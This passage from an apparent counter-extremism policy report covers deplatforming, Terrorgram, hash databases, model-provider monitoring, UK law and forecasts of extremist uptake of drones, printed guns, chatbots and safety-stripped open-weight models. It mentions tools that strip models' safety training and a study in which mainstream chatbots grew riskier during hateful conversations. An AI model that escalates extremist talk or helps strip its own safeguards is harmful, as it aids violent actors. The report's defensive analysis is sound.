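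The researchers tested whether the ban had made the remaining members more active. They matched people who used the same name on both sites and found that, on average, these people posted less after moving. The new sites looked busier per person because the keenest members were the ones who had moved. The evidence is weaker for the incels because the researchers could match only about 13 per cent of the new site's users.

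Among the Trump supporters' posts about their favourite targets, such as Democrats, the share that software rated as severely toxic rose by 0.9 percentage points, a 42 per cent increase. The incels' posts showed no significant change. The software measures abusive language, so these results are weak evidence about violence.

How much a ban achieves also depends on where people can go next. *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (2025) compares two groups that Reddit banned. The first, banned in 2015, moved to Voat, a rival site that had hardly any active users. By the time Reddit banned QAnon communities in 2018, Voat had grown and already had several QAnon communities of its own. Parler, a social network popular with the American right, went offline for about six weeks in early 2021. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users’ activity on fringe social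 media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) used panels of 112,705 people and found that activity on rival fringe sites rose enough to make up for the loss. *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* (Monti, Cinelli and colleagues, 2023) reports that conspiracy communities withstand bans better than other banned communities.

A smaller audience means fewer recruits, but it does less to stop people from sharing skills, because a few dozen experienced members can teach one another as well on a small site as on a large one.

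### Leaders and followers

Removing leaders is a more selective approach. Thomas and Wahedi (2023), in *Disrupting hate*, studied six occasions when Facebook removed several hundred core members of a hate organisation at once. They tracked 26,359 people who had seen or engaged with those members' posts. They could compare audiences that had lost their leaders with audiences that had not yet, because the removals happened on different dates.

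On average, people saw about 0.5 fewer hateful posts per day, down from 4.9. The decline held even when the researchers excluded posts by the removed members. The quarter of the audience that had viewed the most of the leaders' content saw and produced more hateful material at first, but within two months had fallen below its earlier level. The main limits are that both researchers worked for Meta, Facebook's owner, that outsiders cannot check the individual data, and that the study could not follow anyone to another platform.

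Followers can also stay together without official leadership. Twitter removed accounts belonging to the Proud Boys, an American far-right group, in August 2018. Zhong and Zhang's *Subdued but Unbroken* analysed over 12 million tweets by about 9,000 of the group's supporters and found that the supporters remained nearly as cohesive as before the removal.

The best-documented action against people who taught violence was against Terrorgram, a network of neo-Nazi accelerationists on Telegram. The network published manuals and lists of targets and celebrated mass murderers as saints. PBS Frontline and ProPublica linked it to 35 crimes, including a 2022 shooting at a gay bar in Slovakia by a teenager its members had coached for three years.

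Telegram banned dozens of the network's channels in early 2021. According to ISD's *Dismantling digital terror* (2025), the organisers responded by forming a smaller, more formal group that concentrated on longer publications. Police arrested one leader in 2022, and the two Americans who took over were good at propaganda but worse at organising. American authorities arrested both in September 2024, and one received a 30-year sentence in December 2025 for soliciting murder and other crimes. The US Department of Justice's *Leader of Transnational Terrorist Group Sentenced to 30 Years in Prison* states that she and other members had given attackers technical and operational guidance.

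ISD found that posts by neo-Nazi accelerationist accounts fell by nearly 72 per cent between August and November 2024. A Europol witness later told a Danish court that activity in the network had dropped by 70 per cent after the two arrests, then to almost nothing after police arrested a third man in Denmark. Madsen, who attended the trial, reports in *Terrorgram's 'Main Voice'* (2026) that the third man had run two of the network's 40 most active profiles.

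The three arrests may not explain all of these effects, because Telegram had changed too. French police had arrested its chief executive in August 2024, and the company then began banning illegal channels more often. Some members also left for other platforms. ISD's *Neo-Nazi accelerationists seek new digital refuge amid looming Telegram crackdown* describes a group with more than 13,000 Telegram subscribers that had attracted nearly 1,000 on its new platform. By mid-2025, accelerationists also had a new web forum, where ADL's *The Terrorgram Collective* found members still sharing the network's old publications. Two teenagers who attacked American schools in December 2024 and January 2025, after the arrests, had cited the network's publications or earlier attackers linked to it.

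No study has directly tested whether removing a few skilled teachers slows the spread of a technology more than removing many followers. The evidence on Terrorgram and Facebook concerns posting, and manuals remain available after their writers go to prison. Teachers probably matter most when a skill takes practice. Islamic State's vehicle bombs got worse as its engineers died, and Boko Haram's AI units might have formed much later without visiting trainers. A chatbot that anyone can install in one step needs no teacher, so arrests should slow its spread less.

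### Terrorist designations

Britain banned Terrorgram as a terrorist organisation in April 2024, and the United States imposed sanctions on it in January 2025, after it had largely collapsed. According to GNET, an American designation of this type has mainly financial consequences, which matter little to a network with hardly any money. The Counter Extremism Project found white supremacist channels discussing the need for another platform soon after the announcement. A designation may have more effect by giving the companies that host extremists a clear reason to remove a group's material.

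Designations fit loose networks badly because nobody formally joins them. Hall (2025), the independent reviewer of Britain's terrorism laws, examines this problem in *The Terrorism Acts in 2023*. A British tribunal has held that an organisation needs no hierarchy, only some interaction between people taking steps towards a shared purpose. Hall warns that defining "organisation" too broadly could lead to people being treated as terrorists for their opinions. He cites Turkey, which treated users of one encrypted messaging app as members of a banned group.

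The Danish defendant said that he had only been sharing news and that the case was an attack on his freedom of expression. The court found that he had produced propaganda for a terrorist network. In April 2026 it sentenced him to six years in prison, and he appealed.

### Databases of known files

Platforms can also act against the material itself. Any picture or video can be reduced to a short code called a hash. Identical files produce identical hashes, and some types of hash also recognise slightly altered copies. Companies can therefore share hashes of known terrorist material, without sharing the material itself, and block uploads that match.

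The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body, runs such a database. GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the code-sharing site GitHub were among seven new members in 2025, so its work now reaches beyond social media. A similar system for child abuse images is older and more tightly controlled. According to IWF's *All-time hash data*, human assessors view every image and a separate team checks their decisions.

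Hash matching cannot detect new pictures, and image generators make them in seconds. Hall thinks generative AI could be a "game-changer" for anyone trying to get past this kind of moderation. He adds that many propagandists may not bother, because they can already post in places with no moderation.

Newly made images are also hard for people to judge. VOX-Pol describes AI-generated pictures of a mass murderer riding a child's pink bicycle or ordering at a kebab shop. Some pictures like these received many thousands of engagements on mainstream platforms. Matching is still useful for established manuals, because people who want working instructions tend to share the same trusted files.

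A wrong entry in a shared database can also lead every platform that uses the database to remove the file. This risk is greater for terrorist material than for child abuse images, which are illegal almost wherever they appear, because a clip from an Islamic State video may belong in a news report or a war crimes case.

### Monitoring hosted models

The provider of a hosted model can see activity that social media companies cannot, such as a user asking the model about a target on Monday and about weapons on Thursday. Software can flag this pattern to staff, who can close the account, look for other accounts with the same payment details, warn other companies or call the police.

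Bans are easy to get around. Former Boko Haram members told Juelich that they switched accounts when a service blocked them. Account sharing also makes bans harder to enforce, because when several sovereign citizens split one subscription, their questions all appear in a single history.

Companies could make switching harder by warning one another. VOX-Pol recommends regular channels between AI developers and social media platforms, with a way for outside researchers to contribute. In early 2026, GIFCT set up a group on sharing such warnings. The warnings need to cover more than one type of offender. Neves found that AI companies' published misuse reports concentrate on cybercriminals, and that their cybercrime and extremism teams work largely separately. Both teams could miss a member of the Com who steals passwords and extorts children.

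A provider also has to decide what to do about a user whose behaviour is worrying but legal. In *Radicalisation in Closed Loops*, Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan (2026) tested ten chatbots with prompts about antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants, and graded about 1,800 responses. One in 30 responses from mainstream chatbots was high-risk, compared with nine in ten (162 of 180) from Gab's. The mainstream chatbots' average risk score rose during conversations, from 1.6 to 2.1 on a five-point scale. Only Claude consistently calmed the conversation down.

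Dukić and colleagues want providers to develop responses between refusing a request and calling the police, such as referring a user to a support service. A referral makes sense for a lonely teenager, who might move to a worse chatbot if banned, but it would be a poor response to someone who has a weapon and a date for an attack. Misjudging the risk can have serious consequences. OpenAI decided not to alert local police about a user who later allegedly carried out a shooting.

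Reporting more people would also do harm. Suppose a service has 500 million users, of whom 1,000 are planning violence. A system that flags 90 per cent of them and one in 10,000 of everyone else would flag 900 dangerous people and about 50,000 harmless ones. Fewer than one flag in fifty would be correct. The people wrongly flagged would include novelists, worried parents and people with intrusive thoughts, and some might stop asking for help if they expected a visit from the police. Human review and a high threshold for reporting reduce this harm, but they also let some real plots go unreported.

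### When use moves to local models

Providers lose all these options when someone runs a model on their own computer, but the rest of a plot is harder to hide. Plotters still have to buy materials, and a German shop's report of a suspicious purchase helped stop one attack. Many also talk. Madsen notes that Denmark's two most recent far-right terrorism cases began when police investigated online threats. The police dropped those investigations, but by then they had found evidence of terrorism offences on the suspects' devices. If the suspects had used a local model, it would not have hidden the threats, and police might have found its file on the devices.

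Families often know something as well. Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert studied 119 lone-actor terrorists in the United States and Europe and reported in 2014 that about 64 per cent had told family or friends they intended to do something related to terrorism. The study covered only people who acted or tried to, so it doesn't show how many similar remarks lead to nothing. Such disclosures might also become less common if plotters confide in chatbots instead of friends. Even so, a relative who knows whom to call may be more useful against private AI use than any technical control.

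### Possessing instructions

In Britain, section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect or possess information likely to be useful to a terrorist, and since 2019 it has also covered viewing such material online. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the person planned an attack. A reasonable excuse, such as journalism or academic research, is a defence, but a curious teenager may not have one. In France, by contrast, the Constitutional Council twice struck down a law against habitually visiting terrorist websites in 2017.

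AI could make possession offences less useful. Hall expects people who can question a chatbot to have less need to keep a well-known bomb manual, so prosecutions under section 58 may decline. Someone who saves a chatbot's instructions could still be guilty, but a general-purpose model on a laptop is software that millions of other people also have.

Hall found a larger gap in the law on chatbots that encourage terrorism. A person who privately discusses violence with such a chatbot usually commits no terrorist offence, because no other human receives the messages. The chatbot's creator is also hard to prosecute, because they could not know exactly what it would write.

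One solution is a tool-type offence, like the British offence of making or supplying hacking tools. Prosecutors would have to prove what the program was for, but not that anyone had used it. Hall sees two problems with applying this to terrorism. A broad version could cover a satirist, or the developer of a general model who knows that a few of its many users will misuse it. Under a narrow version, prosecutors would have to prove that someone had designed the model to commit a specific terrorist offence, which would be very difficult.

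He therefore prefers an offence covering programs specifically designed to stir up hatred on grounds of race, religion or sexuality. This might apply to a chatbot built to spread antisemitism. It would leave out most models with their safeguards removed, because the people who modify them usually have other purposes.

The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026) reports that Britain plans to criminalise possessing, supplying or modifying AI models made to generate child abuse images. The offence would target the tool itself, but the purpose of these models is much easier to define than that of a "terrorist chatbot".

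Hall doesn't think the case for a new terrorism offence is urgent. In July 2025 he knew of no chatbot designed for terrorist radicalisation. He also stresses that people are not normally responsible for what their audience does. The man who murdered a worshipper near a London mosque in 2017 had been obsessed with a BBC documentary, but the BBC committed no offence by showing it. But Hall recalls how slowly the law responded to the internet, and thinks an offence could at least warn technology companies not to offer such chatbots to the public.

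### Prevention and exit programmes

Prevention programmes try to reach people before they commit a crime. Britain's Prevent programme takes referrals from teachers, police and others, and offers mentoring to some of those referred. It received 8,778 referrals in the year to March 2025, more than a third of them for children aged 11 to 15. Critics object that it makes teachers report on their pupils and discourages young people, especially Muslims, from discussing politics.

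The programme has also struggled with people who have no clear ideology. The teenager who murdered three girls in Southport in 2024 had been referred to it three times between 2019 and 2021, and officials closed his case each time. A later review found that they had given too much weight to his lack of a distinct ideology. Officials could easily make the same mistake with members of nihilistic networks, many of whom are minors and some of whom are victims of extortion themselves.

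There is little evidence that prevention reduces violence, mainly because so few people would have become violent without it. In 2020 Sarah Carthy and colleagues reviewed experiments with counter-narratives, messages meant to undermine extremist claims. The messages changed some attitudes linked to radicalisation, but there was little sign that they reduced people's intention to act violently.

Exit programmes help people who want to leave a movement. Exit-Deutschland, which works with German neo-Nazis, has reported that only about 3 per cent of its participants return to extremism. But people who volunteer for such a programme have already begun to change their minds, and many would have left without it. These programmes may still slow the spread of technology, because a former member who knows how to build a weapon or run a model can stop teaching others and can tell the police or researchers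 what the network has learned to do.

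## Estimating the speed and extent of uptake

How long police, companies and prevention programmes have to prepare depends on how quickly extremists take up a new tool. This section roughly estimates uptake to the end of 2028 from the record of drones, printed guns and chatbots. The calculations and probabilities are this report's own unless a source is named. The probabilities are judgements, because there are too few cases to derive them statistically.

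### Adoption lags compared

| Technology | Public release | First trial | First attack | Routine use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer drones | 2010–2013 | August 2014 (1 to 4 years) | October 2016 (3 to 6 years) | Spring 2017 (4 to 7 years) |
| Printed guns, first design | May 2013 | 2017 (about 4 years) | October 2019 (6 years 5 months) | None found |
| Printed guns, improved design | March 2020 | 2020 (under 10 months) | None found by August 2025 | None found |
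| Hosted AI | November 2022 | 2023 (about a year) | 2024 (1 to 2 years) | 2024 (1 to 2 years) |
| Open-weight AI | March 2023 (leak) | March 2023 (2 weeks) | None found by December 2026 | None found |

The table's drone row covers Islamic State, and its hosted AI row mostly covers Boko Haram. *The Exploration of Terrorist's Use of Unmanned Aerial System* (Genest, 2019) dates the first armed drone attack to September 2014, when Hezbollah struck a rival group in Syria. The table omits that attack because Iran supplied Hezbollah's drones, so the date is little help in estimating how long a group needs to adapt a shop-bought drone.

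Comparing rows within a column can mislead because the tasks and actors differ. In the open-weight row, anonymous forum users wanted offensive text, while in the drone row, an organisation with workshops and paid staff wanted a weapon.

Two comparisons are fairer because each pairs similar users and similar products. Armed groups with money and trainers took four to seven years to make routine use of consumer drones and one to two years to make routine use of chatbots, both of which are commercial products. Fringe extremists tried the improved gun design and the leaked model, both free files that hobbyists helped to refine, within a year.

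Attack use is the hardest column to compare, because a drone or a gun has to work in the attack to count, while a chatbot counts if the attacker merely consulted it. CSIS cites an Indian charge sheet which reportedly states that the main accused in the November 2025 Delhi bombing used both YouTube and ChatGPT to learn about explosive devices. This counts as attack use of hosted AI, but it doesn't show whether ChatGPT provided any information that the videos didn't.

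Later events could still fill the cells marked "none found." Open-weight AI has gone three years and nine months without a known attack, but the first attack with a printed gun took longer than that to occur. A first attack also does not mean that others will soon follow. More than three years after the Halle attack, GNET had counted no other attack with a printed gun.

### The Bass model

Frank Bass, an American marketing scholar, published a model in 1969 to forecast sales of new consumer goods. It assumes that people adopt a product for two reasons: some find it by themselves, and others copy people who already have it. In any period, the chance that a remaining non-adopter adopts is

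p + qF

where p is the rate of independent uptake, q is the strength of imitation, and F is the share of eventual adopters who already have the product. A review of 213 applications of the model, published in 1990, found average yearly values of about 0.03 for p and 0.38 for q.

Suppose that 1,000 people in a fringe community would eventually use a safety-stripped model. Let p, the yearly chance that someone adopts without being influenced by earlier adopters, be 0.01. This is lower than for ordinary products because most of these people already have a hosted chatbot. Let q, the strength of earlier adopters' influence, be 0.4. In the first year F, the share who have already adopted, is zero, so 10 people adopt. In the second year F is 0.01, the chance of adopting rises to 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.014, and about 14 of the remaining 990 adopt. By the end of the fifth year the total is 104.

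Easier installation mainly raises p, because a person can succeed without help. A coaching community mainly raises q, because each user makes it easier for the next one to start. The table triples p for easier installation and doubles q for a coaching community.

| Case | p | q | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 5 | Year 6 | Year 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.01 | 0.4 | 10 | 43 | 104 | 150 | 210 |
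| Easier installation | 0.03 | 0.4 | 30 | 125 | 282 | 384 | 497 |
| Coaching community | 0.01 | 0.8 | 10 | 59 | 202 | 339 | 525 |
| Both | 0.03 | 0.8 | 30 | 170 | 500 | 715 | 886 |

Coaching has no effect on uptake in the first year, when there is nobody to copy, and its effect doesn't exceed that of easier installation until the seventh year. A service that stops offering stripped models by default would therefore do the most good early on, while arresting or banning the people who teach others would matter more once a community has a fair number of users.

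Tripling p is plausible, since the monthly number of new applications built on stripped models grew more than fourfold as installation became easier. The tool that automated the removal of safety training also increased the number of people producing such models, from about 640 to more than 1,055, according to *Uncensored Open-weight Models*. About half of the tool's users published only one model, compared with roughly 70 per cent of those who used older fine-tuning methods, so the tool also seems to have kept people involved. These figures cover producers and developers, few of whom are extremists. There are no comparable figures for q, so doubling it is an assumption.

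The model does not narrow a forecast much. If year one began with the leak of March 2023, year six ends shortly after the end of 2028, and by then the four cases range from 150 to 715 users. The ceiling of 1,000 is also invented, and in practice it matters more than p or q. The model assumes that nobody stops using the product, although many people who try a downloaded chatbot presumably give it up within a week.

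Fitting the model to real data does not solve the problem. Bass estimated his model by regressing each year's new adopters on the running total and its square. Applied to the yearly counts of right-wing printed-gun incidents in *Printing Terror* (Veilleux-Lepage, 2024), this method gives a ceiling of about 20 incidents using data up to 2022, when 22 had already happened. Adding 2023 doubles the ceiling to about 40. In the summer of 2024, Veilleux-Lepage told the trade site 3DPrint.com that his total had already reached 38 (*3D Printing Terror?*).

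Christophe Van den Bulte and Gary Lilien showed in 1997 that when an adoption curve is fitted to data, the estimated ceiling tends to fall close to the latest total, whatever the eventual number. A policymaker who relied on such a fit at the end of 2022 would have concluded that right-wing interest in printed guns was finished, even though the next year was its busiest.

Simple doubling rules are no better at predicting uptake. *Printing Terror* quotes a Canadian lawyer who compared the growth in criminals' printed guns to Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Police in Ontario submitted 213 privately made guns for tracing in 2023, up from five in 2020. But over the same years, right-wing incidents worldwide rose from four to 11, with no growth between 2021 and 2022.

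### How many extremists are in the printed-gun figures?

*3D Printed Gun Arrests in 2024 Steady, Yet Lower than 2023* counts 342 arrests from 2013 to mid-2024. In the separate sample used in *3D-Printed Firearms and Terrorism*, 15 per cent of cases were linked to terrorism. If the same share applies to the arrests, a rough estimate is that about 51 were linked to terrorism.

The arrest figures are consistent. Subtracting the 64 arrests of early 2024 and the 34 of late 2023 from the total leaves 244 by the middle of 2023. The Wire gives totals to that date of 166 for North America, 48 for Europe and 24 for Oceania. These add up to 238, which leaves six for the rest of the world. This agreement confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show that the data are complete, because The Wire's numbers evidently come from the same count.

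The multiplication is the weak point in the estimate of 51 people, because one source counts people arrested and the other counts cases, each of which may involve several arrests. Fifteen per cent of Dass's 165 cases is about 25, half that estimate. If the two sources covered the same events, there would be about two arrests per case, and the two results would agree.

That agreement is partly luck. The large operations that inflate the arrest total, such as those in Marseille and Quebec, targeted traffickers, so terrorism cases may involve fewer arrests each than criminal ones. Dass lists 97 people in his 80 cases involving youths, or about 1.2 per case. At that rate, 25 terrorism cases would involve only about 30 people.

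The share also varies with the sample. Of those 80 youth cases, 19 (24 per cent) had links to terrorism, which would raise the estimate to about 82. Far-right cases alone, which CSOH put at 36, made up 11 per cent of his larger database in August 2025. That share would lower the estimate to 38. UNIDIR's figure of 52 counts extremist incidents and covers 14 more months, so its closeness to the estimate of 51 is a coincidence.

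Missed arrests affect the number of terrorism-linked arrests and their share of the total differently. Newspapers cover a neo-Nazi with a printed gun more reliably than a drug dealer with one. If the count found 80 per cent of terrorism-linked arrests and 40 per cent of the rest, the true numbers would be about 64 terrorism-linked arrests and 728 others, and the terrorism share would be 8 per cent. The estimated number of extremists would rise by a quarter while their share fell by almost half, so the absolute number is safer to use.

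Some cases are publicly linked to extremism only years after the arrest. Australian police arrested a man in Adelaide in September 2021 and found a gun he had 3D-printed, but his white nationalist motive became public only at his trial in May 2024. *Printing Terror* leaves out three other cases because the ideology was unclear. Counts for the most recent two or three years are therefore nearly always too low, and an apparent fall in 2024 or 2025 may disappear as trials finish.

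Allowing for all this, a reasonable estimate is that between 30 and 80 people had been arrested by mid-2024, which is very few given that the files had been public for eleven years.

### Ranges to the end of 2028

Each figure below is the probability that credible public evidence of at least one case will exist by 31 December 2028. "Trial" means a task connected with violence, harassment or blackmail, because the far right has already used open models to write offensive text. "Routine use" means that one community or group uses the tool regularly for six months or more. "Attack use" includes planning and preparation, and foiled plots count. "Robots" are factory-made ground machines, which excludes drones and the homemade vehicles used in Iraq and Syria.

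| Tool and user | Talk | Trial | Routine use | Attack use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models, fringe communities | Already happening | 85–95% | 45–70% | 40–70% |
| Open-weight models, armed groups | 90–97% | 60–85% | 20–40% | 25–45% |
| Robots, fringe communities | 90–97% | 15–35% | 1–5% | 2–8% |
| Robots, armed groups | 90–97% | 50–75% | 5–15% | 20–40% |

#### Open-weight models

Someone in a fringe community will very likely try an open model, and may already have done so. An Islamic State sympathiser has claimed to have asked a model with its safeguards removed about explosives, but the claim is unproven. Routine use is less certain because hosted chatbots remain more convenient.

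The estimate for attack use starts with ICCT's twelve known plots in almost 22 months, or about 6.5 a year. At that rate, there would be around 14 more by the end of 2028, or 27 if the rate doubled. Doubling would not be surprising. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026) covers 39 attacks and 35 plots, according to WaterISAC, which shares security information among American water utilities. Adding the EU's 45 attacks makes 119 incidents in 2025, about eighteen for every known plot involving AI. The definitions differ, and the American review includes violence that grew out of personal grievances, but AI use clearly has a lot of room to grow.

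The next step is to estimate the share of those plots that would involve an open-weight model. None of the 30 or so cases that Tech Against Terrorism has collected is publicly known to have involved one. Even if investigators had ruled this out in all 30, the true share could be as high as 10 per cent, because at that rate 30 cases would still include none about 4 per cent of the time. A share of 2 to 10 per cent gives 0.3 to 2.7 expected plots involving an open-weight model, and a 24 to 93 per cent chance of at least one.

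The narrower range in the table is partly a judgement. More capable models will reach home computers during 2027, which makes the low end too low. But evidence from seized computers often takes years to become public, so the public may not learn of a 2028 plot until 2030.

Armed groups have the laptops and people to run downloaded models, but they have less reason to, because Boko Haram has mostly got what it wanted from hosted services. If armed groups did use downloaded models, outsiders would learn of it slowly, as they did with Boko Haram's use of hosted chatbots.

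These are probabilities of single cases, so a high one does not mean that most members will take part. If a fringe community adopts open-weight models for routine use, perhaps 1 to 5 per cent of its active members would use them for anything connected with violence or extortion. This is the weakest estimate here, because nobody has surveyed such a community.

#### Robots

Genest uses a theory by the sociologist Everett Rogers, who argued that an innovation spreads faster if people can try it and see that it works. Anybody can test a downloaded model in private for free. A robot costs thousands of dollars, needs space, and has no record of success in terrorism for others to observe. It also competes with simpler weapons. Firearms featured in 69 per cent of the American incidents in 2025, and a robot that has difficulty with doors offers very little to someone who can buy a rifle.

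If a fringe community tries using a robot, the most likely case is that a member of the Com hijacks someone's home robot to film or frighten a victim. Without that possibility, the range would be about 5 to 15 per cent.

Armed groups have more uses for robots, such as carrying ammunition or explosives over open ground. Foreign trainers could also bring experience from Ukraine, so a single attack with a factory-made ground robot is quite possible. Routine use would require spare parts and a steady supply, which the groups in the Sahel lack even for drones.

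### Published forecasts

The forecasts by terrorism researchers described here give no probabilities, so they are hard to score, but a few are old enough to check. In November 2019 Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues expected violent groups to bring AI into all aspects of their operations, including recruitment, finance, surveillance and attack planning. They classed particular uses as either likely within five years or merely possible. By late 2024 Boko Haram was using chatbots at every stage of an attack, and Islamic State's Afghan branch had reportedly been running AI courses for its propagandists since 2023. The forecast was accurate for one or two organisations but premature for the rest, and there is little evidence on surveillance or finance.

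Genest argued in 2019 that armed drones had reached the "early adopter" stage and that many more groups would soon use them. More groups did, but JNIM's first drone attack came almost four years later. The "early adopter" label also couldn't be verified at the time, because Rogers defined his stages as shares of everyone who eventually adopts, and nobody could know in 2019 how large that group would be. Estimating the ceiling in Bass's model poses the same problem.

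Basra was more cautious in 2022, when he wrote that attempts by extremists to print guns might become routine. Right-wing incidents rose the following year, broadly in line with his forecast. Attacks with the guns, which he had not predicted, did not follow.

All three writers recognised a real trend, but the two from 2019 expected it too soon or described it too broadly. The ranges above allow for such errors, particularly in the columns for routine use and attack use.

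Recent forecasts are mostly restrained. CSIS expects a modest increase in the competence of low-level actors and no dramatic rise in sophisticated attacks. This forecast is about how much AI helps attackers, so it is compatible with high probabilities in the table, which counts a plot even if the model's advice was useless. Elkind expects 3D-printed weapons to spread among jihadists in the long term, but only within a niche.

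Fishman's forecast of AI-guided attacks within a few years is bolder. There seems to be roughly a 15 to 35 per cent chance that, by the end of 2028, an armed group will use a drone that picks out its own target. The software exists, but no armed group is known to have tried it.

### What would change the estimates

| Range | Would raise it | Would lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Talk, all rows | Regular tutorials in place of passing mentions | Little, except for armed groups and robots if monitoring finds no interest |
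| Open-weight, fringe: trial and routine use | Members helping one another with set-up for months; a popular messaging bot | Installation services dropping stripped models; only talk found through 2027 |
| Open-weight, fringe: attack use | A model file on an arrested plotter's computer; identity checks on hosted chatbots | Many more trials in which every plotter used a hosted service |
| Open-weight, armed groups: all uses | Captured laptops with downloaded models; hosted services shutting groups out | Former members still describing paid accounts |
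| Robots, fringe: all uses | Hijackings of home robots; cheap machines that do unfamiliar tasks without set-up | Makers requiring verified accounts; robots still needing specialists |
| Robots, armed groups: all uses | Ground robots seized from a group; deliveries by a state sponsor | Drones becoming cheaper and harder to jam |

If trials revealed 50 more plots in which police identified the model and none was local, bringing the total to 80, the highest plausible share of plots using local models would fall from 10 per cent to just under 4. The estimated range for attack use by fringe communities should then drop to roughly 20 to 45 per cent.

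Identity checks on hosted chatbots are in the "raise" column because they would probably lead some plotters to download a model instead. The checks would probably still reduce AI-assisted plots overall, so an official who looked only at the open-weight figures could wrongly conclude that the checks had failed.

Elkind thinks that a successful jihadist attack with a printed weapon would greatly increase the risk of wider uptake, and an attack planned with a stripped model might do the same. The far right's experience is inconclusive. Its cases increased after the Halle attack, but the improved gun design came out only five months later and probably explains more of the increase.

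Researchers can observe ease of use more quickly than they can observe attacks. Each month they can count new applications built on models stripped of their safeguards, and they can see within weeks whether a fringe community has begun helping its members install them. By contrast, a court may need three years to establish what was on an attack plotter's laptop.
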